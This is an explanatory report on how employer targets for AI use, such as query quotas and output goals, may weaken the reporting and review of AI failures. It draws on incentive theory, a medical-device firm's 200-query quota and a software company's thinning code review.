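# How targets for using AI at work affect the reporting of AI failures

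## Usage targets, feedback channels and the reasons they might conflict

A usage target is a required or rewarded amount of AI use at work, such as a number of queries per month or the share of staff who open a tool each week. In 2025 and 2026 a growing number of employers set such targets for chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps and can act on files, software or services. These employers and the systems' developers also depend on staff to notice when the systems go wrong. Developers can test a system before release, but the main way to find later failures is post-deployment monitoring, which means watching how the system behaves once real users depend on it.

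Managers at the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, want each employee to use the tool steadily and report its failures. Rewarding use may discourage employees from reporting those failures. No published study appears to have counted error reports before and after an employer set a usage target. The concern is based on incentive theory, a few AI rollouts whose records researchers have examined, and older experience in insurance, hospitals, workplace safety and air traffic control.

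### What employers ask for

Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, made the best-known statement of the trend in April 2025. In a memo that Fortune (2025) reported, he called effective AI use "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify" and said the company would add questions about it to performance and peer reviews. That passage does not specify how much staff should use AI. In the extract that the programmer Willison (2025) posted, Lütke explained that many people give up when their first prompt does not return what they wanted, and that feedback from peers would help them learn. He also promised that staff would share their "Ws (and Ls!)", wins and losses, as they experimented. An employer can therefore expect staff to use AI and also invite them to talk about failure, at least on paper.

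Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had bought licences for two AI coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, when its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, heard that it might take quarters to get the engineers to adopt them. He posted in the company's Slack, asking every engineer to start by the end of the week. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying, "I mandated it." According to *Coinbase's CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn't Adopt AI Tools* (Shibu, 2025), engineers who missed the deadline had to explain themselves to Armstrong on a Saturday, and those without a good reason lost their jobs. Shibu also reports that Coinbase aimed to raise the share of new code generated by AI from 33% to 50% by the end of September. The firings punished engineers for not starting to use the tools, rather than for using them too little or criticising them. Still, an engineer who had seen colleagues fired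 might hesitate to complain about Cursor in the same Slack.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites both companies and uses "mandate" for anything from a stated expectation to enforced adoption. Many policies between those extremes set numerical targets. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required 200 queries a month from each employee. The BBC reported that KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, built a dashboard that tracks whether its US staff meet a 75% usage target. Amazon set a weekly-use goal of 80% for its internal coding tools, according to the newsletter AI Central (2026), and for a time ran a leaderboard of AI use.

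Some targets are collective. Korn Ferry's *The 'Carrot' Approach to AI* (2025) describes a law firm that promised every employee $1,000 if the firm used Microsoft's Copilot a million times in a year. Starbucks ties a quarter of its technology staff's bonuses to department-wide goals that include AI adoption, according to The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI* (2026). Under the law firm's scheme, an employee who skips twenty uses lowers the total by 0.002% of the goal, so the money alone gives almost no reason to keep using a bad tool, and any pressure to do so would have to come from colleagues who want their bonus.

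Performance reviews can also cover AI use. *How Managers Weigh Employee AI Use in Performance Reviews* (Sweeney, 2026) reports that Conductor, a New York marketing-technology company, rates its 250 employees from "role model" to "does not demonstrate" on how effectively they use, innovate with and champion AI. An employee who reports many errors may know the tool better than any colleague and still not look like a champion of it. The security company Mimecast says it does not reward the amount of use. However, *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) also reports that Mimecast's own AI agents regularly send managers accounts of each employee's use. Staff there could reasonably suspect that the amount of use counts anyway.

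It is hard to say how widespread these practices are. In October 2024, half of US workers who were not self-employed told the Pew Research Center (2025) that their employer neither encouraged nor discouraged AI chatbots. Later surveys disagree widely. AI Central cites a poll of 1,295 US business leaders in which 58% of companies required employees to use AI. In Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,078 US workers, 6% said they were required to use AI. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since a business leader can truthfully say yes when the rule covers a single department. Both polls also come from commercial websites, and neither deserves much weight.

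*AI skills now linked to promotion and performance at work* (Tilo, 2026) reports on a survey by HiBob, a seller of human-resources software, of 1,200 people who make decisions about AI at their firms. Of their organisations, 67% linked AI proficiency to promotions, 50% to performance ratings and 28% to pay. These figures suggest that judging staff on AI is common, but a firm can assess proficiency without counting how often staff use AI, and there seems to be no good figure for how many employers require a set amount of use. The named examples also come mostly from technology and consulting, where AI use is unusually heavy. Gallup puts daily use at 44% of employees in technology, against 8% to 17% in seven of the ten industries it compares.

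Managers have understandable reasons for counting AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. It found that 69% of firms used AI and that nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm in the previous three years, though they expected gains in the next three. When firms have spent money on AI and seen little result, usage is the most readily available figure. Leslie Caputo, an organisational psychologist at the coaching company EZRA, told HR Dive that leaders can show usage figures to the board. In *Use AI on the Job—Or Else*, published by the consultancy Korn Ferry, its head of AI strategy, Bryan Ackermann, attributes the trend to "a massive push to prove that AI investments made sense".

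A better reason for usage targets is that people may otherwise use AI less than would help them. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers relied less on AI advice when evaluators could see how much they took, and performed worse as a result, even though they knew the evaluators had been told to look only at expected accuracy. So some workers avoid a useful tool for fear of looking dependent on it, and a target could give them an acceptable reason to use it.

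Several employers scaled back their push for AI use during 2026. SHRM, the US association of human-resources professionals, reported in August that Duolingo, the language-learning company, had dropped AI use as a standalone performance measure. It also reported that Accenture, which had tied top promotions to regular AI use, had asked staff to stop using AI for simple tasks. According to The Star, Walmart capped the use of an in-house agent and Uber limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool. The accounts of these reversals focus on cost and pointless use and do not mention lost error reports.

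### How news of a failure travels

A feedback channel is any route by which news of a failure reaches someone who can fix it. Most workplaces have several, and a usage target could affect each differently.

| Channel | What it carries | How a usage target could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Error report: a deliberate message from a user that the system did something wrong | The fault, in the user's words | Writing it takes time and may look like resistance |
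| Override: a recorded decision by a person to depart from what the system advised | The case, the advice and the person's own choice | Managers may read overrides as a failure to adopt the tool |
| Open workaround: getting the job done by avoiding the system or its checks, in plain view | The kinds of task on which people do not trust the tool | Workers hide the workaround |
| Peer review | Errors that a colleague catches in AI-assisted work | More output leaves less time for each check |
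| Incident review | The causes of a harm or a near miss | A finding against the tool embarrasses whoever set the target |
| Appeal | Complaints from customers, patients or applicants | Outsiders have no target to meet, but the staff who handle their appeals may |
| Usage log | Who used the tool, when and for what | Filler use, which serves the target and not the work, makes a poor tool look popular |

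Workarounds can also go unseen, in which case nobody else learns of the failure. A worker who redoes the assistant's figures by hand without telling anyone leaves the fault for the next person. Under-reporting is the gap between the failures people notice and those they report. It excludes errors that nobody notices, which no reporting system can capture.

The usage log also holds information about people who do not use the tool. Where use is voluntary, employees decide for each task whether the tool is worth opening. If a firm's accountants use an assistant for letters but never for tax tables, someone should find out why, even if none of them has filed a report.

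When an employee stops using an AI tool, that is only weak evidence that the tool failed. Among workers who had never used chatbots for work, Pew found that 36% gave as a major reason that their job had no use for one, 22% were not interested and 10% did not know how. None of these answers identifies a particular fault. Lütke's view that people give up too early also deserves serious consideration, since a clumsy prompt and a bad tool can both leave a log with one query and nothing after it. Someone has to ask the employee which it was. Under a quota, nobody has a reason to ask, because an employee who would have stopped keeps submitting queries. A cap on spending also makes the log harder to interpret, since an employee who stops may only be saving budget. Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, made the decision to stop somewhat more informative when he said of AI's help with a job that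 "if it can't, we're not going to force you".

### Four links from target to missed failure

The suspected harm runs through a chain of four links.

1. The target changes recorded use. People use the tool more, partly for their work and partly to reach the number.
2. Users become less willing to report failures or to bypass the tool openly, because doing either may cost them money or standing.
3. The people who receive reports have reason to play them down, since their own results depend on adoption too.
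4. Those who monitor the system miss failures. They see heavy use and few complaints and conclude that the tool works.

The evidence is strongest for the change in recorded use. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query at the medical-device company, which showed staff filling the quota with repeated and off-task queries. There is much less evidence that users stop reporting failures. Caputo told HR Dive that tracking AI use can feel like surveillance and wears away "the willingness to push back on bad AI outputs", but this is an opinion unsupported by any count of reports, and Caputo's company sells coaching. *Barriers to AI Adoption* offers indirect support, since workers in its experiment changed how they used AI once others could see it, and got worse results. This makes it plausible that visibility would also affect what people are willing to say about the tool, though the experiment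 did not measure error reports.

Schemes like the one at Starbucks give the people who receive reports a clear motive for resisting them. If a department's bonuses depend partly on adoption, neither its head nor its staff will welcome a report that might lead to a tool being switched off. Having a motive doesn't mean people act on it, and the older cases from insurance and hospitals provide more evidence about whether they do than the AI rollouts.

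If staff report fewer failures, monitoring may still lose little, because customer appeals and incident reviews may reveal what staff kept to themselves. Monitoring can also suffer even if every employee keeps reporting faithfully, because use meant only to meet the target makes the usage log less reliable. A good tool also produces heavy use and few complaints, so a fall in reports after a target is introduced could mean that the tool improved or that people learned to use it, rather than that they stopped reporting failures. An independent count of failures is needed to distinguish these explanations.

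### Why a reward for use could cost reports

In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr gave examples of organisations that rewarded one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but reward publication. Kerr argued that people in such organisations respond sensibly to the rewards they face, so urging them to do better does not address the cause. An employer that rewards staff for querying an AI tool while hoping they will be candid about its failures fits this pattern closely.

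In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually quoted in a later, shorter form, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Usage is a much weaker sign of how useful people find a tool when they are required to use it. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a stronger claim in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that relying heavily on a number to make decisions corrupts the number and also distorts the activity it measures. For AI usage targets, Goodhart's law predicts that usage logs will be misleading, and Campbell's law predicts that the work and the reporting of AI failures will get worse as well.

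Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the argument its standard mathematical form in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). A stripped-down version, without the uncertainty and risk aversion of the original, goes as follows. A worker divides effort between using the tool, *u*, which the employer counts, and reporting its faults, *r*, which the employer does not. The employer pays *p* per unit of use. The worker gets a private benefit *b* from each unit of reporting, out of professional pride or the wish for a better tool. Effort costs the worker

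½*u*² + ½*r*² + *k·u·r*,

where *k*, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how far the two activities get in each other's way. The worker picks *u* and *r* to make *pu* + *br* minus this cost as large as possible. As long as both come out positive, that means *p* = *u* + *kr* and *b* = *r* + *ku*, and solving the pair gives

*r* = (*b* − *kp*) / (1 − *k*²).

When *k* is positive, reporting falls as *p*, the reward for use, rises, and it stops once *p* reaches *b*/*k*. With *b* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, the worker supplies one unit of reporting when *p* is 0, two thirds of a unit when *p* is 1, and none when *p* is 2. The employer causes this fall by rewarding use more, without penalising reporting. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task can't be measured, an employer may do best to pay a flat wage, with no reward for the task that can be.

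Whether a reward for use raises or lowers reporting depends on the sign of *k*. Filler queries take time away from writing up faults, which makes *k* positive. But people who use a tool for real work also find its faults and learn to describe them. If that effect dominates, *k* is negative and a reward for use raises reporting. The theory does not determine the sign of *k* in a given workplace.

### One employee and one fault

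Invented numbers show the same choice at the scale of a single error. An employee finds that the AI assistant misreads dates in one type of contract. A fix would save the employee $12 worth of rework. Writing the report takes ten minutes, or $5 of time. There is a 2% chance that a manager takes the report as resistance and marks the employee down, at a cost of $100, which makes an expected loss of $2. Having reported the fault, the employee can hardly go on using the assistant for those contracts, and gives up 20 uses before the fix arrives. If each use earns a reward of *w* dollars, the employee reports only when

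12 > 5 + 2 + 20*w*.

The right-hand side is $9 at ten cents per use, so the employee reports, and $17 at fifty cents, so the employee says nothing. The choice changes at 25 cents. The employer's interest is the same at every rate. If 200 colleagues handle such contracts and each would save $12, the report is worth $2,400 to the firm, but the employee weighs only $12 of that.

Most real targets set a threshold rather than rewarding each query. If the quota is 200 uses a month, an employee who already has 260 can give up 20 without penalty, but one who would otherwise finish with 205 would miss the quota and receive the full penalty. Any underreporting of AI failures should therefore be concentrated among employees close to the quota.

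Filler use can make an employee more willing to report an error. If the employee can replace the 20 lost uses with throwaway queries at fifteen seconds each, the loss shrinks to five minutes, or $2.50. The total cost of reporting is then $9.50, even at fifty cents per use, and the employee reports after all. The filler makes the usage log less accurate, but in this example an employer who eliminated it and kept the same reward would lose the error report.

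Fear of seeming resistant to AI can stop an employee from reporting failures even when there is no reward per use. If *w* is zero and the chance of a bad mark rises from 2% to 8%, as might happen where reviewers look for champions of AI, the cost of reporting is $13 and the employee keeps quiet. So expecting employees to use AI without setting a numerical target, as Shopify does, could in principle silence them as effectively as a quota. A manager who visibly welcomes bad news could undo the effect of either.

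The opposing hypothesis is that targets bring in people who would otherwise never have used the tool, and that more users doing more kinds of work will find more of its faults. If so, an employer with a target could receive more error reports than one without, even if each user reports a smaller share of the failures they notice.

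## A medical-device company that required 200 AI queries a month

The most detailed record of how employees behave under an AI usage target comes from a large medical-device maker in China. Gong and colleagues, of the University of Hong Kong, obtained the text and time of every query employees sent to the company's internal AI assistant between March and December 2025. In that period the company imposed a quota of 200 queries a month and then halved it, at different times in different branches. The logs show how employees met the quota and which queries they stopped sending when it fell.

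### The assistant and the quota

The company, which the researchers call MedTech Corp, has around 9,000 workers in 46 branches. It built its AI assistant on language models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and trained it further on its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could get a customer profile and a tailored pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand. The company opened the assistant to all non-production staff on 1 March 2025. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of them had sent it at least one query.

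On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered every non-production employee, about 5,000 people, to submit at least 200 AI queries a month. Employees who fell short once would get a formal warning, and those who fell short repeatedly would be fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), a short case study of the company, adds that the warning applied only to employees who submitted fewer than 180 queries. It also says the policy "encouraged genuine feedback", but doesn't describe how staff were supposed to give it.

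The quota got people to try the assistant. The share of staff who had used it at least once rose to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. The company introduced the quota in every branch at once, so there is no comparison group, and some of these people would have tried the assistant eventually. But 31% of staff sent their first query in April alone, and the quota is by far the most likely reason. After three months of threatened fines, about two in five staff had still never sent a query. The researchers don't report how many fines the company imposed.

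### How staff reached 200

Employees who used the assistant mostly stopped when they reached the quota. Excluding months in which an employee sent no queries, 12% of monthly totals were exactly 200 and 95% were 220 or lower. If people had used the assistant only when it helped, some would have sent 90 queries and others 350. The spike at 200 is also odd because employees were warned only if they fell below 180. They may not have known about this leeway, or may not have trusted it.

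They also put off many of their queries until late in the month. Each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries in the first half of the month and 7% to 8% in the last few days. Someone sending 200 queries at that pace would go from about six a day to about fifteen.

Gong and colleagues looked for two kinds of filler, repeated queries and off-task ones. A query counted as repeated if it exactly matched one the same employee had already sent that month. To find off-task queries, the researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, label each query as clearly work-related, generic, or personal. They gave the model the query's text, the employee's position, branch and department, and the firm's line of business. It did not receive the date, the target in force or the employee's sales, so these could not bias its labels. Its instructions included examples of personal queries,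 such as a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish. Generic queries, such as questions about spreadsheets, made up about 3% of the total and counted as work.

Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task.

The researchers checked the model against three people, who independently labelled 1,000 randomly chosen queries. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the model and the majority of the human labellers was 0.815, which is high. A second method gave similar results by comparing the wording of each query with descriptions of the firm and the employee's job, without using a language model's judgement.

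The 31% could be too high or too low. It could be too high because an employee may send the same question twice after a poor first answer. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that repeats clustered near the monthly deadline and became rarer when the target fell, although the assistant had not changed. The true share of filler may well have been higher than 31%, however, because changing one word was enough to keep a query from being counted as a repeat. The model was also instructed to treat a single term from the employee's own field as clearly work-related, so queries consisting only of product names would have counted as real work.

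Some personal use happens without a quota. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 10% of the use of Microsoft's workplace chatbot is personal and 82% to 89% is for work. The paper does not count repeats separately, so the comparison with MedTech is only rough.

### Halving the target

In July 2025 headquarters lowered the requirement to 100 queries. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and the branches read the memo differently. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched at once, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing 200 queries in December. The assistant's screen showed employees their running total but not the target, so they depended on local managers to tell them about the change.

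Because of this confusion, the researchers could compare branches that had adopted the lower target with branches that had not, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that queries per person fall from 110 to 75 in a branch that has just adopted the lower target, and from 110 to 105 in a branch that has not. The drop of five presumably comes from something that affects both branches, such as a holiday or fading novelty. The researchers would attribute the remaining 30 to the lower target. Staff at a well-run branch might read memos sooner and also sell more, but steady differences like these don't affect the result because the method compares changes.

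The method assumes that the branches would have followed parallel trends if none had switched. Gong and colleagues found no sign of diverging trends before the switches, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it switched. They also reshuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times. The real estimates for total queries, filler and sales were far outside the range of nearly all the estimates from the shuffled dates.

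The table gives the estimated effect of the lower target on each employee's monthly queries. A query counts as "useful" if it was neither repeated nor off-task, since the researchers could not see whether the answer helped anyone. The subgroup figures are sums of the published coefficients.

| Group | All queries | Repeated or off-task | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | −29 | −26 | −3 |
| Staff who had come within 20 of the 200 mark in some month | −59 | −39 | −20 |
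| Other staff | +1 | −13 | +14 |
| Staff who had used the assistant before the quota | −53 | −38 | −15 |

For staff as a whole, filler made up about nine tenths of the decline. The loss of about three useful queries is not statistically significant, but the data are reasonably compatible with anything from 14 fewer useful queries to 7 more (the 95% confidence interval). A loss of 14 would have mattered, because the average branch had about 50 to 60 useful queries per person in the months before the cut.

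The small average also combines opposite changes in two groups. After the cut, staff who had been sending around 200 queries a month sent less filler but also about 20 fewer useful queries a month, which suggests that the higher quota had been prompting some real work. Staff who had not been near 200 sent more useful queries. Perhaps a target of 100 seemed worth attempting to people who had given up on reaching 200, but the study doesn't test that explanation. Queries with the top score for relevance, those about a specific daily task with a concrete product and customer or set of data, rose by about 11 per person per month, which favours the lower target fairly clearly.

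Lowering the target therefore reduced filler queries but didn't eliminate them. The spike in monthly totals moved from 200 to 100, with 11% of totals now exactly 100, and 18% of queries were still repeated or off-task. The lower target didn't seem to discourage new users, since first use rose briefly when branches adopted it. The study doesn't show whether a target of 50 queries, or no quota, would have been better still.

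### The sales result

Gong and colleagues estimate that monthly sales rose by 7% among sales staff whose branches adopted the lower target, with a confidence interval of 1% to 14%. For a company deciding whether to relax a quota, this is the most attractive result in the study, but it is also the least secure. The researchers had individual sales for just over 500 people in eight branches, while the company has more than 2,000 sales staff, according to the case study. The estimate stays close to 7% when any one branch is dropped, so no single branch produced it, but eight is still a small number of branches to compare.

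The estimate also looks large compared with the study's other evidence. In months when a salesperson made more repeated or off-task queries, their sales were lower by about 0.025% per additional query. The lower target cut about 28 such queries a month per salesperson, which would imply a sales gain of 0.7%, a tenth of the estimated effect.

The rest may have come from something that this calculation leaves out. For example, salespeople may no longer have had to rush through filler queries in the last days of the month, when they were trying to close deals. That would fit Holmström and Milgrom's model. The true effect may also be well below 7%. Gong and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the possible channels. The result still counts against the idea that more recorded use means better work, because sales did not fall when use did.

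### What the usage log stopped showing

Before the quota, the log showed management that most staff did not find the assistant worth opening, but not why. The case study attributes this to habit, which is a common reason. In Gallup's survey of organisations that make AI available, 46% of employees who never use it said they preferred to keep working as they do now, while 43% cited privacy and security and 43% had ethical objections. People who had never sent a query could hardly have been reacting to bad answers. The few who had tried the assistant and then stopped might have known about its faults, and a manager could have identified them from the log and asked them.

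After the quota, an employee who found the assistant valuable and one who found it useless could both record 200 queries a month. Information-systems researchers recognised this problem long before chatbots. Seddon and Kiew (1994), in *A Partial Test and Development of the DeLone and McLean Model*, cite an earlier review by William DeLone and Ephraim McLean, who held that usage is "only pertinent when such use is voluntary". Seddon and Kiew were studying a university accounting system that staff had to use, so they asked 104 users how useful it was instead of measuring how much they used it. MedTech could have asked its own staff the same question in a short survey.

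The lower target restored some of the lost information. Under the 200-query quota, only 5% of monthly totals exceeded the target by more than a tenth, compared with 25% under the 100-query quota. An employee who goes well past the requirement has probably found a use for the tool, so queries above a quota are more informative than those below it, and a low quota leaves more room for them.

Companies can also look for dissatisfaction in the wording of queries. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of their exchanges, but a language model found positive or negative feeling in what they typed in about 8%, most of it negative. Developers who sounded unhappier were slightly less likely to use the assistant again in the following weeks. Employees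 under a quota don't have the option to stop, but their annoyance may still show in their logged queries.

Filler queries make this kind of evidence harder to interpret. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding and diagnosing failures in AI agents' conversations, treats rephrasing a question as a sign that the user is dissatisfied. At MedTech, a user might also have rephrased a question just to reach the monthly target. Counting every repeat as dissatisfaction would therefore raise false alarms, while discarding them all as filler would miss real retries. Filler also adds to the total number of uses, which makes any failure rate calculated from that total look lower.

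Most employers would have even less evidence, because few record the text of employees' queries and AI providers do not share it by default, according to Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, studied engineers at the software company JetBrains. The company's records showed how many tokens (the small units of text by which providers bill) each engineer's coding agents consumed, but not what the engineers had asked for. The paper also calls existing reports of employees inflating their AI use anecdotal. The MedTech logs provide measurements of the practice, though only at one company and for one kind of tool.

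### The complaint that reached headquarters

MedTech had the text of every query, but headquarters did not look at it before cutting the requirement. It made the cut because branches passed on employees' complaints that 200 queries a month took too long and were hard to complete. The researchers did not classify the queries until May 2026, ten months after the cut.

Staff facing warnings and fines still objected to the target, their branches passed the objection up, and management halved the target within about three months. A plain complaint had brought about a change that the log had not, which is some evidence against the strongest fears about usage targets. The decision was passed back down less effectively, and 15 branches were still enforcing the old target in December.

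But complaining about a quota is safer than reporting a fault in the assistant. Thousands of employees had the same quota, so nobody stood out by complaining about it, and they could object to the number while praising the tool. Someone who reports that the assistant misstated a regulatory requirement is criticising the chief executive's project, and may be the only one doing so. The complaints at MedTech don't show whether anyone was willing to report such a fault.

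Gong and colleagues did not measure error reports, before or after the quota. They also had no record of whether employees relied on the assistant's answers or how often those answers were wrong. Their study shows that a usage target can lead employees to make many queries just to meet it, but it does not show whether the target makes them less likely to report failures.

If the company had counted error reports in each branch, the staggered switch could have shown whether they rose or fell when the quota was halved. Staff who had hovered around 200 uses a month would have been the most important to watch, because losing a few uses could have made them miss the quota. The existing logs might still help a little. Some employees presumably told the assistant when an answer was wrong, and a researcher could search the text for these objections, which the original classification did not include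 as a category.

A larger experiment may also fail to show how incentives to use AI affect the reporting of its failures. Berndt and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption*, registered a trial of incentives for using an AI engineering assistant at a multinational manufacturer, with about 1,500 teams randomly assigned to individual incentives, team incentives or none. The registered outcomes cover how much engineers use the assistant, how productive they are, whether they share what they learn and whether they intend to keep using it, but not how many errors they report.

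## A software company that set out to double output with AI, and what happened to code review

MedTech's quota distorted its usage log, but a target can also weaken peer review. The fullest record of this comes from a mid-sized software company that He and colleagues followed from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the company's code changes, the number of changes had roughly tripled, and people were reviewing a smaller share of them.

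At most companies, programmers propose a change to the product's code by opening a pull request, which shows every altered line. A colleague reads it, comments on particular lines, and approves it or asks for corrections. After approval, someone merges the change into the shared code from which the company builds its product. Review catches some faults before they reach customers. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite evidence that projects with more participation in review have fewer defects after release, though this may be because careful teams both take part in review more and write code with fewer defects. When AI wrote the code, a reviewer's comment is also feedback about the AI if it reaches someone who can correct the tool or its instructions.

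### A target for output

The company, which the researchers do not name, sells a customer-support platform. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling their productivity through AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. It paid for the AI coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and set no limit on their use.

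This was a target for output achieved through AI, rather than a usage target like MedTech's. Engineers who merged twice as many changes would have met it whether or not they used AI. He and colleagues mention no bonus or penalty for individuals, and they had no count of error reports. The case therefore can't show whether rewarding use makes people report fewer failures, but it does show what can happen to peer review when people use coding tools heavily, as a usage target is meant to make them do.

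The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The researchers used the same difference-in-differences method as the MedTech study to compare each developer's monthly output before and after that developer started using AI.

Average output rose from 21 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. In the main estimate, each developer's own AI use accounts for a smaller increase, of about 1.5 times. Output rose by roughly 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing over the following months.

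The change linked to the date of the email was small. Because the email reached everyone at once, the researchers could not separate its effect from other company-wide changes. A company that bought the same tools without setting a target might have seen similar changes in code review.

### Twice the load for each reviewer

Pull requests increased 3.1-fold while reviewers increased 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review, in which an AI system comments on the change, rose from about 19% to 84%.

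The table converts these percentages to counts by applying them to the growth in volume from a base of 100 pull requests, so the figures are approximate.

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong or only a glance, and the records do not show which.

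Some of this was company policy. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Waiting times had become a problem. At the peak in 2025, one change in ten took more than about 66 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merging. That figure later fell, but mainly because more changes skipped human review with comments. Among changes that still received it, one in ten took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

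How much protection the company lost depends on how good the automated reviewers were. Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 open-source changes, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, counting only its top five comments. It also identified 64% of the bugs that people found only after merging. This second result favours automation because the original review had missed those bugs.

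The AI reviewers did considerably worse on private company code, where finding a bug more often requires knowledge of the wider project. The software company's bots also reviewed code before Opus 5 was released. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found 48% of the open-source bugs overall, while Opus 5 found 72%. Because He and colleagues do not say which models the bots used, it is unknown whether the company itself lost or gained.

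Even a good automated reviewer may not replace a colleague's feedback. If a bot finds a fault and the coding agent fixes it, the code improves, but perhaps nobody learns that the agent keeps making the same mistake. A team could search the bot's written comments for recurring faults if someone had the job of doing so.

### Little gaming and no jump in reverts

He and colleagues checked whether developers had reached the target without doing more real work. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, so developers had not used the easiest trick, splitting each change into several small ones. They had not padded their totals with routine maintenance either, since new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The timing is also evidence against gaming,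 because output rose when each person started using AI rather than when the company introduced the target.

Unlike the throwaway queries at MedTech, which affected nobody else, a pointless pull request changes code that colleagues have to work with. Still, AI can make code longer without making it more useful, and none of the checks measured what the added code accomplished.

The evidence on quality is also fairly reassuring. A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and that share should have risen if thinner review had let through a lot of broken code.

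The researchers also looked at what developers did in the week after merging an AI-written change. Developers opened a bug fix in the same repository (a store of related code) 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also opened a new feature there 4.8 points more often, which suggests they were busier in general. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no significant excess of fixes at either seven or fourteen days. They take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

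### What reverts and quick fixes miss

The number of reverts can rise even as their share of pull requests falls. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, the estimates imply 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests, so the revert share falls by about a fifth. Bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6-fold. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers could not tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI.

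Both measures also depend on someone noticing the fault, and the follow-up measure counts it only if the original author fixes it quickly. Suppose an AI-written change miscalculates refunds in one currency. A customer complains six weeks later, and an engineer on another team corrects the calculation in a different repository. Neither measure counts the fault, because nobody reverted the change and the original author did not write a fix within fourteen days. Staff may also end an outage by restarting a service or switching off a feature, without opening a pull request. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

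Figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, are less comforting but hard to interpret. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites the company's data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, spent 91% more time on review and had 9% more bugs. The bug count grew much more slowly than the number of changes, but a team that reviews less thoroughly may also find fewer of its bugs.

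### Short of time or afraid to object?

Reviewers at the software company seem to have been overloaded. They kept writing about as many reviews with comments as before, as one would expect if they had a fixed amount of time and attention. AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and were just as likely to receive a human review. If reviewers had become afraid to criticise AI, those changes should have drawn fewer comments. However, the researchers interviewed nobody, and a reviewer might comment freely on a faulty line but still not tell a manager that the tool was unsuitable for the job.

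For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more about their experience of code review. Among respondents who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 42% said they felt pressure to review faster more often than before, and 13% said less often. Asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. One interviewee said that many people "just rubber stamp" pull requests. These are self-reports, and the survey's response rate was 9%, but they describe the same shortage of attention that appears in He and colleagues' records.

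Part of the extra work comes from authors who submit AI-written code they do not understand. In the survey, 49% said authors were more often unable to explain a change, while 26% said less often. The reviewer then has to work out what the change is for as well as whether it is correct. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when AI-written code arrives without enough explanation, testing or human ownership.

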